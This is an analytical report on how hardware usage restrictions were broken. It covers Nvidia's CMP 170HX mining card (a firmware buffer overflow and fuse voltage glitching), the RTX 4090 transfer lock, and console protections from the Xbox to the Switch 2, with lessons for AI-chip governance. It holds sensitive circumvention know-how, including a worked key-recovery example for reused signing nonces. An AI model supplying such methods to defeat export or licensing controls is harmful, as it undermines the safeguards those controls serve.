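Accounts differ on what enforced the limits inside the chip. King of Computer Media's *Best-value modded AI card appears! NVIDIA CMP 170HX mining card cracked* (2026) attributes them to one-time fuses. In a conference talk, *FACEB13D exploit*, Krohn (2026) said that the firmware limited computing speed and memory. His group had loaded 170HX firmware onto an engineering sample of the A100 and compared the behaviour.

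Later events make the two accounts easier to reconcile. In 2026, software alone removed the multiply-add throttle and most of the memory limit, so firmware must have been enforcing both, even if it read the settings from fuses. Only an attack on the fuses themselves increased the number of active units and unlocked the rest of the memory and the faster PCIe generations. The missing capacitors had to be soldered on.

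### Programs that avoid the slow instruction

Owners first got around the throttle by changing their programs. If a programmer turns off the fused multiply-add when building a program, the card multiplies and then adds, using two separate instructions that Nvidia had not slowed. This can restore at most half the full speed, because each instruction does half the work, but that is still 16 times the throttled speed, which is 1/32 of full speed.

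Xing tested this method, which came from the open-source community. He connected an 8 GB card to a small PC through an external cable and ran general benchmarks, some of them both with and without the fused instruction. He left one stress test unmodified as a control. FP32 speed rose more than 15-fold, close to the theoretical 16-fold. Xing also timed language models with the benchmark in llama.cpp, a popular program for running them on modest hardware. The models ran more than three times as fast at some levels of numerical precision.

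The language models probably gained less because the throttle was only one of their bottlenecks. A model writing an answer spends much of its time reading its own parameters from memory, and the card's memory was already fast. Krohn described the 170HX as highly capable at writing answers even before anyone unlocked it. The throttle had also left the card's speed on 16-bit numbers, which many AI programs use, largely intact.

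*All GB/s without FLOPS* reports that the throttle slowed FluidX3D, a fluid simulation program, to 2,276 million cell updates per second. After the owner changed two lines of its code, it reached 7,681 million, or 90% of the speed of a 40 GB A100. Another of the owner's simulations ran fast without any change because it did so little arithmetic between memory reads that the throttle barely affected it.

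The method was less useful to people who could not rebuild their software. Many scientific libraries contain routines that experts hand-tuned around the fused instruction. Splitting that instruction also makes the computer round twice instead of once, which can spoil calculations that depend on the extra precision. Changing a program also could not add memory to the card. A model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in four bits, needs at least 35 GB, over four times the card's 8 GB.

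### Pry's attack on the security coprocessor

The owner who wrote *All GB/s without FLOPS* thought it unlikely that anyone would remove the remaining limits by modifying the firmware, because Nvidia signs it. In June 2026 Jon Pry, a researcher at Arizona State University, published *A Canary in the Crypto Mine*, which showed how to remove most of those limits without modifying the firmware.

Pry attacked Falcon, the security coprocessor on these cards. King of Computer Media describes the weakness as a buffer overflow, a type of memory-safety flaw. In a buffer overflow, a program accepts more data than it has set aside space for, and the excess overwrites other memory. The flaw was in a start-up program that Nvidia had written and signed, so the chip accepted it. Pry did not need to steal a key, forge a signature or open the card.

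Falcon had failed under attack before. After hackers broke the start-up protection of the Nintendo Switch, a games console with an Nvidia chip, Nintendo used a Falcon processor in the console to check the start-up code. *How not to provide secure access to a secret* explains that attackers defeated this protection too. Newer data-centre chips also rely on security firmware to protect customers' data, so such flaws matter beyond old mining cards.

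Pry's method let the host computer change settings that Nvidia had reserved for its own firmware. Changing them removed the multiply-add throttle, unlocked the hidden memory and doubled the speed of each PCIe lane. King of Computer Media reports that the changes remained after the card was reset and the driver reinstalled.

Nearly five years passed before anyone publicly broke these limits, but a tool that people could download followed within weeks. By July someone had rented eight unlocked cards and published benchmarks of them. A developer called Amogh Munikote released the free tool, cmpunlocker, which Tom's Hardware covered on 18 August in *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM*. Without any soldering, it raised the usable memory from 8 GB to 64 GB on one version of the card and from 10 GB to 40 GB on the other.

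### Reconciling the reported speeds

King of Computer Media says that Pry's unlock raised FP32 speed from 0.39 to 94 TFLOPS, an increase of about 31 times, but 94 is about 240 times 0.39. The 94 must be wrong, since even an ordinary A100 reaches only about 19.5 TFLOPS in FP32.

The 31-fold increase is nearly right. The July benchmarks, posted in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*, measured an unlocked speed of 12.6 TFLOPS, 32 times the restricted speed. This is exactly the maximum implied by the card's specifications, so the unlock removed the whole throttle. Results from the eight cards differed by less than 2.5%. Another post in the thread estimates 6.3 TFLOPS for an unlocked card, but the measurement contradicts it.

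For AI, the more important gain was in the tensor cores, which specialise in multiplying matrices. *All GB/s without FLOPS* had found no benefit from them on the restricted card in the one mode it tested. After the unlock, the forum benchmarks recorded 163 to 171 TFLOPS on 16-bit numbers. Krohn claimed the full 200 TFLOPS in the talk.

### What software could not unlock

Pry's attack did not remove every limit. He found no way to enable the third generation of PCIe or the memory's built-in error correction. To use all 16 lanes, an owner still had to solder 24 tiny capacitors onto the board. Pry noted that his failure to remove the remaining limits did not show they were unbreakable.

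The tensor cores also stayed slow on 8-bit whole numbers, a format that some AI programs use to save time and memory. In the forum benchmarks, they reached 44 trillion operations per second, just over a quarter of the card's 16-bit speed, whereas an A100 handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Users avoided the problem by choosing models that store their parameters in four bits but calculate in 16.

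The slow connection to the host had a larger effect. A model can be run on two cards by splitting every layer between them, but the cards must then exchange data throughout the calculation. If each card instead holds half of the layers, only the result of the first half has to pass between them. With a model of 72 billion parameters, two unlocked cards processed a long prompt at 1,167 tokens (pieces of words) per second when each had its own layers, but at only 416 when they shared every layer.

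Arranging the work by layers made the old cards useful. Eight of them ran GLM-5.2, a language model with 744 billion parameters, and generated about 30 tokens per second over the original four-lane connection. They processed very long prompts at 2,675 tokens per second. The tests did not include training. Cards that train a model together usually have to exchange much more data, so the slow connection probably still seriously restricted training.

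### An attack on the fuses

Five months after Pry's paper, a hardware researcher who publishes as Kate removed most of the remaining restrictions. Kate (2026) reports the physical attack in *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card*. She briefly disturbed the supply voltage to gain control over the chip's one-time fuses, and could then permanently set new ones.

Kate found that blowing some additional fuses on the GA100 relaxes a restriction. An owner can therefore override Nvidia's settings with new ones, even though nobody can practically restore a blown fuse. In a sound design, blowing more fuses would only restrict the chip further. A designer of AI chips could easily avoid this logic error.

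The table shows how the 8 GB card changed.

| | As sold | After the software unlock | After the attack on the fuses | A100 with 80 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 multiply-add speed (TFLOPS) | 0.39 | 12.6 | 22.8 | About 19.5 |
| Usable memory | 8 GB | 64 GB | 64 to 80 GB | 80 GB |
| Active computing units | 70 | 70 | About 120 to 126 | 108 |
| Fastest PCIe generation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| NVLink | No | No | Yes | Yes |

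Kate's modified card was also about 18% faster than an A100 in a test of 16-bit arithmetic, at 85.9 TFLOPS against 72.5. This is probably because Nvidia turns off some working units even in the A100, so that it can sell chips with a few defects as the same product. But Amir (2026), in *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*, cautions that the claim that the card beats an A100 rests on this one benchmark. The benchmark did not use the tensor cores, which do most of the computation in AI.

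The parts for such an attack cost $8, according to Leong (2026) in *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU*. Ernicke says the work requires soldering and between one and 48 hours of repeated attempts, and that a mistake can ruin the card. *NVIDIA CMP 170HX* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a hobbyist who got 80 GB and 126 computing units on 15 November, five days after Kate's article. The work took nearly 15 hours, with help from AI coding tools. Other owners reported both successes and failures later that month.

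This work would be slow but feasible for a firm. If each card took 24 hours, roughly the middle of Ernicke's range, a workshop running 50 at once could unlock 1,000 cards in 20 days. That would be much easier than the laboratory attacks on silicon that only a state could mount.

Kate says she told Nvidia's product security team about the flaw before she published. Nvidia can correct the design in future chips, but a firmware update probably couldn't fix the fuse controller in cards already sold.

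### How reliable the recovered memory was

Chipmakers often turn off defective parts of a chip, but they also turn off working parts to sell a cheaper product. An owner who unlocks a card cannot know in advance whether the disabled parts work. Tom's Hardware says that Nvidia made the 170HX from chips that failed to meet the standard for the A100. If most of the hidden memory had been faulty, the lock would have concealed little of value.

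Most of the disabled memory worked. Kate wrote and read data throughout the memory of her ten 8 GB cards and ran AI programs on them, finding 80 GB usable on nine cards and 64 GB on the tenth. In the July benchmarks, all eight cards passed a complete check of 64 GB and had no serious faults during the session. Ernicke points out that it remains uncertain why memory was disabled on any individual card. Still, so much of it worked that Nvidia must have disabled much of the memory for commercial reasons.

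The version sold as 10 GB turned out to be worse. Kate says it contains only about 40 GB. Popular AI reports that owners could make it display 80 GB, but that programs then froze or failed when they tried to use more than about 40 GB. This seems to conflict with King of Computer Media's account of Pry's paper, in which a 10 GB card expanded to 80 GB passed a check of every memory address. Perhaps Nvidia put different memory on different batches.

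Other evidence is weaker. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX Prices Surge Past $1,000* calls 32 or 40 GB a more realistic expectation for many cards, but cites no source. King of Computer Media noted in August that nobody had independent data on long-term stability, and a few months of use by enthusiasts cannot provide it. Instability would matter more to a company running thousands of these cards without error correction than to a hobbyist who can tolerate an occasional crash.

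### What the unlock did to resale prices

Resale prices roughly show how much the restriction reduced the cards' value. Xing puts the average price in 2021 at $4,000 to $5,000. After Ethereum mining ended, closed mining farms sold the cards in China for $400 to $500, according to *All GB/s without FLOPS*. By 2026 prices had fallen further, and users of Nvidia's forum remembered paying $150 to $200 before the software unlock became public.

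One of them recalled a price of $600 on the day of the announcement. On the trading site Alibaba, sellers messaged buyers who had ordered cards for $500 to $600 and told them to pay double or cancel. The average price on eBay soon reached about $1,300. King of Computer Media gives a lower range for China in early August, 3,000 to 4,000 yuan (roughly $450 to $600). It also warns that some dealers were using the news to sell cards that nobody had unlocked or could.

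Prices had already risen further by the time of Kate's attack. In November Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU* compared the card with a $20,000 A100. The Chinese news site 华商网's *NVIDIA显卡限制惨遭破解* (2026) put the 8 GB version at about $3,000. The price had risen more than tenfold in less than a year. A shortage of memory chips raised the price of most AI hardware in 2026, so the unlock was not the only cause, but the jump within days of the announcement is hard to explain any other way.

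Even if owners unlocked every card, the cards' total computing power would be modest. Xing estimates that Nvidia sold 12,000 to 37,000 of them. He divided Nvidia's reported mining revenue among the CMP models using three guesses about their shares, and thinks the true numbers are higher. After the software unlock, a card has 70 computing units to the A100's 108, so together the cards would match the computing power of roughly 8,000 to 24,000 A100s.

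The United States barred Nvidia from selling the A100 to China in 2022. Xing hoped that discarded mining cards, which contained the same chip, could relieve part of the resulting shortage of computing power. A restriction that a manufacturer adds for commercial reasons may therefore end up separating products a country can buy from those it can't, even though no one designed it for that purpose.

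### The RTX 4090's transfer lock

The RTX 4090, a gaming card that Nvidia released in October 2022, had a simpler restriction that mattered mainly for AI. Nvidia's driver did not let one card write directly into another's memory, which is the fastest way for cards working on the same model to exchange data. The data had to go through the host computer's memory instead.

In April 2024 Tiny Corp, a company that builds AI computers from gaming cards, published a modified driver that allowed direct transfers, which had been restricted for 18 months. Nvidia had released the source code for part of its Linux driver, which already contained a transfer method for data-centre cards. The 4090's hardware supported this method, so Tiny Corp could turn it on without needing a flaw in the card's firmware. Anyone with the card and a suitable Linux computer could then install the modified driver.

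### Why the 170HX took longer to unlock than the mining limiter

The mining limiter on most GeForce cards kept more than half of its effect for a little over 11 months. The memory limit on the 170HX held for almost five years. Nvidia had protected the 170HX better, but it had also restricted something that far fewer people wanted.

Until Ethereum mining ended in September 2022, almost nobody had a reason to attack the 170HX's restrictions, because its owners earned their money from that mining, the one use Nvidia had not restricted. The limiter on GeForce cards, by contrast, cost every miner who owned a restricted card daily income, so a company like NiceHash could expect many thousands of users for an unlock. The 170HX's memory limit lasted three years and nine months after Ethereum mining ended.

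Interest grew slowly even after that, because there were few cards and the demand for large amounts of memory at home depended on language models that people could download and run. Tom's Hardware links the hacking of these cards to the memory shortage and high prices of 2026. Once the first unlock had shown what the card contained, other attacks followed quickly. Kate decided to publish after another researcher independently found the same flaw in the fuses. The two discoveries came at about the same time most likely because more people had started looking.

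The quality of the protection also mattered, as two restrictions on the same card show. By October 2023 owners could avoid the multiply-add throttle and recover half of the card's FP32 speed, at least in programs they could rebuild. The memory limit lasted another two years and eight months. The card's owners wanted both the speed and the memory, and the memory was probably more valuable for language models. Programmers could avoid the throttle by not using the slow instruction, but reaching the hidden memory required finding a flaw in the code that the security coprocessor trusted. Pry built a detailed simulator of that processor to exploit the flaw.

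Low demand probably explains more of the gap than good protection does. It accounts for almost all of the first year and a good part of the time after that. But from 2023 the cards were cheap, capable owners were working on them, and the memory limit still held, so the signed firmware seems to have delayed hobbyists by at least a year or two. Low demand would not delay attacks on a restricted AI chip, since its buyers would want the restricted use from the first day. They would also have better tools than the 170HX's early owners did, now that a hobbyist can repeat a hardware attack in 15 hours with an AI coding tool.

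## Games consoles compared: which protections held and which failed

People have been attacking the restrictions on games consoles for longer than those on graphics cards. Consoles sell in the tens of millions, and some buyers have wanted to get around the restrictions from the first day. A console runs only software its maker has signed, and its designers have to defend it against its own owner. PC security usually protects the owner from outsiders (3mdeb, *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1*, 2019).

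According to *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* (Steil, 2005), Microsoft wanted to stop people from using its first console to run Linux, run homebrew or play copied games. Linux, a free operating system, would have turned a console sold below cost into a cheap computer. Homebrew is software that hobbyists write without a licence from the console's maker.

### Seven consoles side by side

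In this comparison, a break counts as serious if it let owners play copied games or control the operating system or a layer beneath it. Hackers often get a small program to run inside a game or web browser long before a serious break, but it can do little.

| Console | Launch | First serious break | Layer that failed | Could the maker patch it? | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Xbox | Late 2001 | About 4 months later | Secret start-up code and its key | Not on consoles already sold | Any owner who fitted a modification chip |
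| Xbox 360 | Late 2005 | 2006 | Disc drive firmware, then the hypervisor | Hypervisor flaws, yes; the drives were still open in 2010 | Owners with a modified drive or old firmware |
| PlayStation 3 | Late 2006 | August 2010 | Operating system, then (December 2010) the signing keys | Operating system, yes; keys, no | Almost every owner at the time |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | March 2026 | Start-up code, through a physical attack | No | Owners of the 2013 model who can solder |
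| Switch | March 2017 | December 2017 (software), April 2018 (start-up code) | Operating system, then start-up code | Software, yes; start-up code, only in new units | At least 14 million owners |
| PlayStation 5 | Late 2020 | By 2025 (software); start-up keys leaked on 31 December 2025 | Browser and operating system | Software, yes; leaked keys, only in new chips | Owners who kept old firmware |
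| Switch 2 | June 2025 | None by July 2026 | Single applications only | Yes | Nobody, for copied games |

Most of the times for the older consoles come from a comparison of 13 locked devices by Steil (2010), in *Playstation 3 Hacking*.

The last column shows who could have used a break, but far fewer people may have done so. The best figures on actual use come from Nintendo's Wii, which hackers broke within about a month of its release in 2006. By late 2010 Nintendo had sold 73 million, about 30 million of them made before it fixed a flaw in the start-up software. *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010) put the number of people using the Homebrew Channel, a free program for launching unlicensed software, at a million, or about 1.4% of owners. That count comes from the program's own developers. It also leaves out owners who fitted a chip to the disc drive to play copied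 games, so the share of consoles hacked was probably higher.

### The original Xbox and the Xbox 360

Microsoft built its first console quickly from ordinary PC parts. According to an analysis by Copetti, neither Intel nor Nvidia would share its designs, so Microsoft had to put the security system outside the two companies' main chips, where attackers could intercept its signals.

The secret start-up code was only 512 bytes long and sat in a support chip. Each time the console started, the code and a secret key travelled to the processor over a very fast connection. A former Microsoft employee told Steil that the developers had thought nobody could eavesdrop on this connection. Andrew Huang, a doctoral student at MIT, built a device that intercepted the data, and recovered the key.

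Other hackers then discovered that the code's check for tampering didn't work. It decrypted the next program but tested only the last four bytes. This would have been enough with a cipher in which one altered byte garbles everything after it, but Microsoft had switched to one that decrypts each byte independently, so an attacker could change the middle of the program and leave the end intact. Sellers soon offered modification chips, which owners soldered to the circuit board to replace or alter the console's software. Early chips needed 31 wires, and later ones needed nine.

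Microsoft corrected much of this in the Xbox 360. It put the start-up code inside the processor, encrypted the memory and gave each console its own keys. It also added a hypervisor, a program that supervises the operating system, to block unsigned code. Hackers still found a way past it within about a year. But fail0verflow, a hacking group that broke several consoles of that period, described the flaws in *Console Hacking 2010, PS3 Epic Fail* (2010) as minor bugs that Microsoft was able to fix.

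The fixes lasted because owners could not easily undo them. The console blew one-time fuses when it installed certain updates, and then rejected older firmware. It also received the latest fixes whenever it connected to Xbox Live, Microsoft's online service, according to lecture slides from the University of Arizona. Attackers eventually bypassed the fuses by using precise timing to make the console accept an old, vulnerable firmware version.

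The disc drive was a weaker part of the design because Microsoft trusted it even though it was outside the protected chip. By 2006 hackers had altered the drive's firmware so that the console accepted copied discs as originals. The rest of the system worked as intended.

### The PlayStation 3's signing error

On paper, Sony's PlayStation 3 had about as many protections as the Xbox 360, but its hypervisor did not check whether code was signed. An attacker who controlled the operating system could therefore play copied games without attacking the hypervisor or the security coprocessor. The hacking group fail0verflow estimated that breaking 20% of the security let an attacker do everything Sony had wanted to prevent.

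In August 2010, a commercial USB device called PSJailbreak attacked Sony's console by imitating several devices at once and giving inconsistent lengths for its data. This made the console overwrite part of its own memory. Sony fixed the flaw, but owners could return to the older firmware by imitating a Sony repair-centre tool, using a key taken from hacked consoles and a leaked repair program.

Sony gave its console a list of old software to refuse, but the console read some of its start-up software twice, once to run it and again to check it. An attacker could supply the old version for the first reading and the current version for the second.

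In December 2010 fail0verflow announced a much worse failure, in the way Sony made its signatures. Sony's method uses a private key *k* and a number *m* that must be random and new for every signature. If *e* is a fingerprint of the file, the signature consists of two numbers: *R*, which depends only on *m*, and

S = (e + kR) / m

One signature leaves two unknowns, *k* and *m*, so nobody can work out the key from it. But Sony used the same *m* every time. Two signatures then share the same *R*, and subtracting one equation from the other removes the key:

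m = (e₁ − e₂) / (S₁ − S₂)

With *m* known, the key follows from k = (mS₁ − e₁) / R.

An example with small numbers shows how easy this is. Suppose k = 5, m = 2 and R = 3. A file with fingerprint 7 gets the signature (7 + 5 × 3) / 2 = 11, and a file with fingerprint 1 gets (1 + 5 × 3) / 2 = 8. An attacker who sees only the fingerprints, the signatures and R can calculate m = (7 − 1) / (11 − 8) = 2, and then k = (2 × 11 − 7) / 3 = 5. Real signatures use enormous numbers and arithmetic based on remainders, but the steps are the same.

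Anyone who has the private key can sign any program, and a console has no way to distinguish that program from Sony's own software. Sony could not simply make consoles reject the key, because they would then also reject the genuine software it had already signed. The mistake was in Sony's signing process, so better protection inside the console's chip would not have prevented it.

When the group gave the talk, it still lacked some keys, including the one for signing games. But it had also found a flaw in the code that loads the operating system, which let an owner run other software every time the console started. According to bushing and colleagues, this flaw already broke the chain of checks on every PlayStation 3 sold.

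### The Switch's start-up flaw

Nintendo launched the Switch in March 2017 with an Nvidia chip, the Tegra X1, that other companies also used. Hackers defeated the console's software protections within the year. *Je Ne Sais Quoi* (hexkyz and SciresM, 2021) recalls a December 2017 conference talk that described attacks on several layers. Nintendo could patch these software flaws.

On 23 April 2018 the researcher Kate Temkin published an attack on the start-up code of the Nintendo Switch's Tegra chip, using a flaw that Nintendo could not patch. The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018) covered the attack the same day. The chip has a rescue mode for repairing broken devices over USB, in which it should accept only signed software. A connected computer could send an oversized request, overflow the space set aside for the reply and take control of the chip.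 An owner could enter the rescue mode by holding down some buttons and bridging two contacts on the side of the console with a piece of wire.

The attack worked before any of Nintendo's protections had started, so it exposed all the secrets on the device, including the encryption keys. Owners had to repeat the attack each time they started the console, but they did not have to open the case.

Makers have good reason to make the first code unchangeable, since an attacker could otherwise replace the program that every later check depends on. But any mistake in that code then lasts as long as the device. The Tegra allowed small corrections through fuses, but the factory disabled this ability before the console shipped. Temkin wrote in a report quoted by Kotaku Australia that "no solution is proposed" for devices already sold. Warren reported for The Verge that at least 14 million consoles were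 vulnerable.

Nintendo fixed the flaw in new units at the factory, but some of these still seemed to arrive with old system software that had a different flaw, according to HotHardware's *Nintendo Switch With BootROM Patch Hits Retail And Stymies Homebrew Folks*. *how not to provide secure access to a secret* reports that Nintendo also could not stop the Falcon coprocessor, its failed second defence for the older units, from accepting old, flawed firmware.

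Several people found the start-up flaw independently. Among them was the group fail0verflow, which had given Google 90 days' notice because Android devices used the same chip. Someone else published the flaw two days before that period ended, according to fail0verflow's *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit*. When a flaw is easy to find, a maker therefore gains little time if only one finder waits to publish it.

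### Why the Xbox One held for 12 years

The Xbox One came out in November 2013, and no one publicly broke its start-up code until March 2026. By then Microsoft had been selling the console's successor for more than five years.

Microsoft designed the Xbox One's custom chip with AMD on the assumption that an owner could tamper with everything outside the chip, including the memory, as the Microsoft engineer Tony Chen explained in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (2019). The designers also expected some security layers to fail, so they protected and signed each one separately and changed the keys between versions. Someone who broke one version of the firmware therefore could not decrypt or run later updates and games, according to RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the summary of the talk that announced the break.

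Microsoft could replace every layer of the Xbox One except the start-up code, so it kept that code very small, at about 19 kilobytes according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*. The chip also inserted random delays, which made it hard for an attacker to disturb it at the right moment.

The researcher Markus Gaasedelen broke the Xbox One's protection by briefly dropping the supply voltage twice. The first drop made the processor skip the step that protects its memory. The second came while the processor was copying data from storage, and made it jump to code that Gaasedelen had placed there. According to an account quoted in Schneier's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026), he had to build new instruments to follow what the chip was doing.

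Each drop worked about once in 100 tries, so both worked together about once in 10,000. If a try took one second, an owner would wait almost three hours on average. Finding the right timing beforehand took millions of test runs.

Microsoft cannot patch the flaw, but few owners can use it. Particle's *Voltage-Glitch Hack Cracks the Original 2013 Xbox One’s Boot ROM* says the method requires soldering and does not work on the later Xbox One S and Xbox One X. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* calls it impractical for widespread use. The original Xbox One's protection has therefore been completely broken in the laboratory, but the hack has not made it easier for most Xbox One owners to play copied games.

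*The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Got Hacked* (2026) argues that the console's protections lasted mainly because hackers had little interest in it, rather than because of its engineering. A commenter on the forum Hacker News pointed out that people who wanted to copy or modify its games could do so more easily on a PC, where the same games were available.

Low interest can explain why nobody made Gaasedelen's effort sooner, but not why the attack took so much effort. Several people found the Switch's flaw within about a year, while breaking the Xbox One's start-up code took new equipment and millions of trials. Microsoft's first two consoles were broken after about four months and about a year, which also suggests that design mattered. The Xbox One's engineering probably ruled out easier attacks, and low interest then delayed the difficult one that worked.

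### Whether permitted homebrew weakens the motive to attack

Any Xbox One owner could also legally run their own programs by registering a developer account and switching the console to developer mode. A Hacker News commenter recalled a Microsoft developer describing this as a deliberate attempt to separate hobbyists from pirates, so that the two groups would have no reason to work together. Slides from the University of Waterloo also describe the mode as a compromise that may delay attacks.

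The idea is older than the Xbox One. In 2005, Steil observed that a single lock against Linux, homebrew and copied games united three groups of attackers who otherwise had little in common. Sony officially supported Linux on the PlayStation 2, which kept one of those groups away and, in his view, gave the company more time before its protection was broken.

The PlayStation 3 is the best test of whether letting owners run Linux deters hacking, because Sony allowed it at first and later stopped. Owners could install Linux through the OtherOS feature, and for over three years nobody broke the console's protections. In September 2009 Sony released a slimmer model without the feature, and in January 2010 the hacker George Hotz got into the hypervisor. Sony removed Linux from older consoles that April. Hackers released PSJailbreak in August and recovered the signing keys in December. Speaking during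 fail0verflow's talk that December, Steil counted 12 months between Sony closing the system and the break, about the same as for the Xbox 360. In *Playstation 3 Hacking* he concludes that if Sony had kept OtherOS, hackers might never have broken the console.

The PlayStation 3's protection had so many flaws that skilled people would probably have broken it sooner if they had been trying hard. Pirates had wanted to break it since 2006, but they apparently lacked either the skill or the money until hobbyists became interested.

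Readers of Steil's article raised good objections. PSJailbreak loaded copied games and did not bring back Linux, and some readers doubted that a company could have developed it in the few months after April. Hotz had also used OtherOS in his attack, so the permitted software helped him break in as well as removing a motive. Steil's table also omits the Xbox 360 disc-drive attack, which was meant to let people play copied games. This omission makes it look as if hobbyists who wanted Linux or homebrew were behind nearly every break.

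Locks tend to last longer when hackers are less interested in breaking them, whatever the reason for their interest. The GameCube, Nintendo's rival to the original Xbox, had weaker protection, but that protection lasted three times as long. Steil attributes this to hackers being busy with the more powerful Xbox.

The argument that developer mode protected the Xbox One is plausible but weaker. Pirates gained nothing from the mode, yet they still failed to break into the console. Some hobbyists were also dissatisfied with the mode. The commenter who recalled Microsoft's strategy would have preferred a hack, complaining that the mode limited the available memory, required a government ID and did not work on consoles that Microsoft had banned from its services.

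### Where the PlayStation 5 and the Switch 2 stand

By the end of 2025, hackers had broken the PlayStation 5's browser and operating system and run Linux on the console. Sony could patch these flaws, as Outlook Respawn's *Why the PS5 BootROM Leak Is a Major Blow to Sony's Security* explains. A hack therefore worked only on consoles that still had the right firmware version. The Cybersec Guru's *PS5 ROM Keys Leaked* (2026), an article on a security blog, says one version of the hack also required a disc of a particular *Star Wars* game or a specially burned disc.

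On 31 December 2025 someone published keys that the PlayStation 5's start-up code uses to load the next program. Sony burned these keys into the chip, so it can change them only in consoles it has yet to build. They are less useful than the PlayStation 3's keys were. According to Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked*, an attacker could use them to decrypt and study the program that starts the console. The attacker would still have to find a flaw in that program. Notebookcheck's *Sony faces an unfixable PS5 vulnerability as BootROM keys are dumped* reported in January 2026 that the leak did not by itself unlock any console. By then the start-up protection had lasted five years, while the software above it had failed repeatedly.

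The Switch 2's protections have held up better so far than its predecessor's. One day after its launch in June 2025, a hacker ran a small program on it, which Tom's Hardware's *Hackers discover Nintendo Switch 2 exploit one day after launch* described as minor. More than a year later, the developer Gezine released a method that worked offline, but it too gave access only at the level of a single application. It did not allow custom firmware or copied games, according to Noorali (2026), in *Switch 2*. The first Switch had lost its start-up protection by about the same age.

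Low demand cannot explain why the Switch 2 has looked secure so far, since Nintendo had sold 17.37 million of them by the end of 2025, according to TechInsights' *Nintendo Switches to a Custom NVIDIA Tegra for the Switch 2* (2026). But the console is still new, and a PlayStation 3 would have looked just as secure at the same age.

### Hobbyists and modification-chip sellers

Hobbyists usually find a way around a console's protections first, and companies then turn it into a product. A commenter called Felix argued under Steil's article that investors rarely fund the search because they cannot know whether there is anything to find. Once hobbyists have shown that a console can be opened, the risk is much lower and companies begin selling products. PSJailbreak was an exception because a company sold the device first. Hobbyists then worked out how it functioned and released versions for cheap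 hardware that many people already owned.

Many hobbyists dislike people who sell modification chips. fail0verflow wrote that it had become wary of publishing attacks because people might use them mainly for piracy. It decided to release its work on the Switch partly because a firm that sold modification chips might otherwise act first. Stated motives are not always reliable, though. Another commenter on Steil's article said he had once developed a hack for piracy and had added obstacles to copying only to protect himself.

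The firm that worried the Switch hobbyists was probably Team Xecuter, the best-known seller of such products. US prosecutors described it as an enterprise of more than a dozen people, with developers who looked for flaws, suppliers who built the devices, web designers and resellers around the world. When console makers added protections, it released new devices to defeat them. Its products worked on the Switch and several other consoles, and some came with pirated games installed.

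In September 2020 police arrested Gary Bowser, a Canadian living in the Dominican Republic who ran the group's websites. He pleaded guilty to two felonies, and in February 2022 a judge in Seattle sentenced him to 40 months in prison. He agreed to pay Nintendo $4.5 million in restitution, according to the Department of Justice's *Public voice and principal salesperson for notorious videogame piracy group sentenced*. Engadget's *Bowser sentenced to 40-month prison sentence for video game crimes* also reports a separate $10 million settlement of a civil lawsuit. Prosecutors estimated that the group cost the industry more than $65 million.

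Prosecutors had asked for five years, partly to deter others, TorrentFreak (2022) reported. Bowser's lawyers replied that he was not the mastermind and that other people had made the real money. Their argument has some support, because two other men named in the indictment escaped punishment. Police had arrested Max Louarn, a Frenchman, abroad, but neither he nor Yuanning Chen, a Chinese national from Shenzhen, was in US custody when the judge sentenced Bowser.

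The arrests came more than two years after the Switch flaw became public. Many owners will not solder or follow long instructions, so it matters that prosecution can make it risky to sell products that make hacking a console easier, but it cannot withdraw free software that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### What online bans add to a lock

A console maker can also punish circumvention by refusing a modified console access to multiplayer games, the online shop and updates. Engadget's *Hackers find an 'unpatchable' way to breach the Nintendo Switch* (2018) mentioned this as one of Nintendo's few remaining options once the company could no longer repair the start-up code. Under its Switch 2 terms, Nintendo may also disable a modified console altogether.

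A ban from online play can deter owners from circumventing a console's protections even when circumvention is possible. An owner who plays online every evening has to weigh free games against losing the service, and many such owners will probably leave the console unmodified. The maker can also keep enforcing bans after the console's lock is broken, because it still controls its own servers.

But the maker first has to notice the change. fail0verflow wrote that the Switch attack left no trace that existing software could detect, as long as the owner did not alter the console's internal memory. One of Steil's commenters recalled that the hackers behind the Xbox 360's modified disc drives kept releasing new versions to avoid Microsoft's bans.

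The same incentive encourages owners to install updates, because Nintendo requires current firmware for online access and new software (SiliconANGLE, *‘Unpatchable’ Nvidia Tegra X-1 flaw affects Nintendo Switch and other devices*, 2018). On the Switch 2, some exploits need a connection to Nintendo's servers, which may force an update that closes the flaw, according to Digital Citizen's *Nintendo Switch 2 Gets a New Offline Userland Exploit*. Gezine's method attracted attention largely because it works offline.

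Neither measure works on an owner who does not want the online service. When Sony removed Linux from the PlayStation 3, owners could refuse the update and give up online play. A reader commenting on *Sony PS3 Security Broken* (Schneier, 2011) pointed out that they could still run Linux and offline games. Someone who can afford two consoles can also keep one for online play and modify the other. A firm could similarly connect a few compliant AI chips to the maker's servers and run the rest offline.

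### How far consoles resemble AI chips

Console makers have several advantages that a maker of AI chips would only partly share. One company controls the chip, the operating system and the shop. Owners install its frequent updates because they want new games. Most owners also live where the maker can sue people who sell circumvention tools. If an AI chip went to a data centre that needed no online service, in a country that protected its owner, the maker would lose most of these advantages. Even the Team Xecuter case led to the arrest of a Canadian in the Caribbean, but the defendant from Shenzhen was still not in custody when the Canadian was sentenced.

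A console also has a simpler rule to enforce, because it only has to recognise programs its maker has approved and can reject everything else. Customers buy AI chips to run programs they write themselves, so a restriction on certain uses cannot rely on a list of approved software. An operating licence or a fixed performance cap is closer to the console model, because the chip only has to verify the maker's own files.

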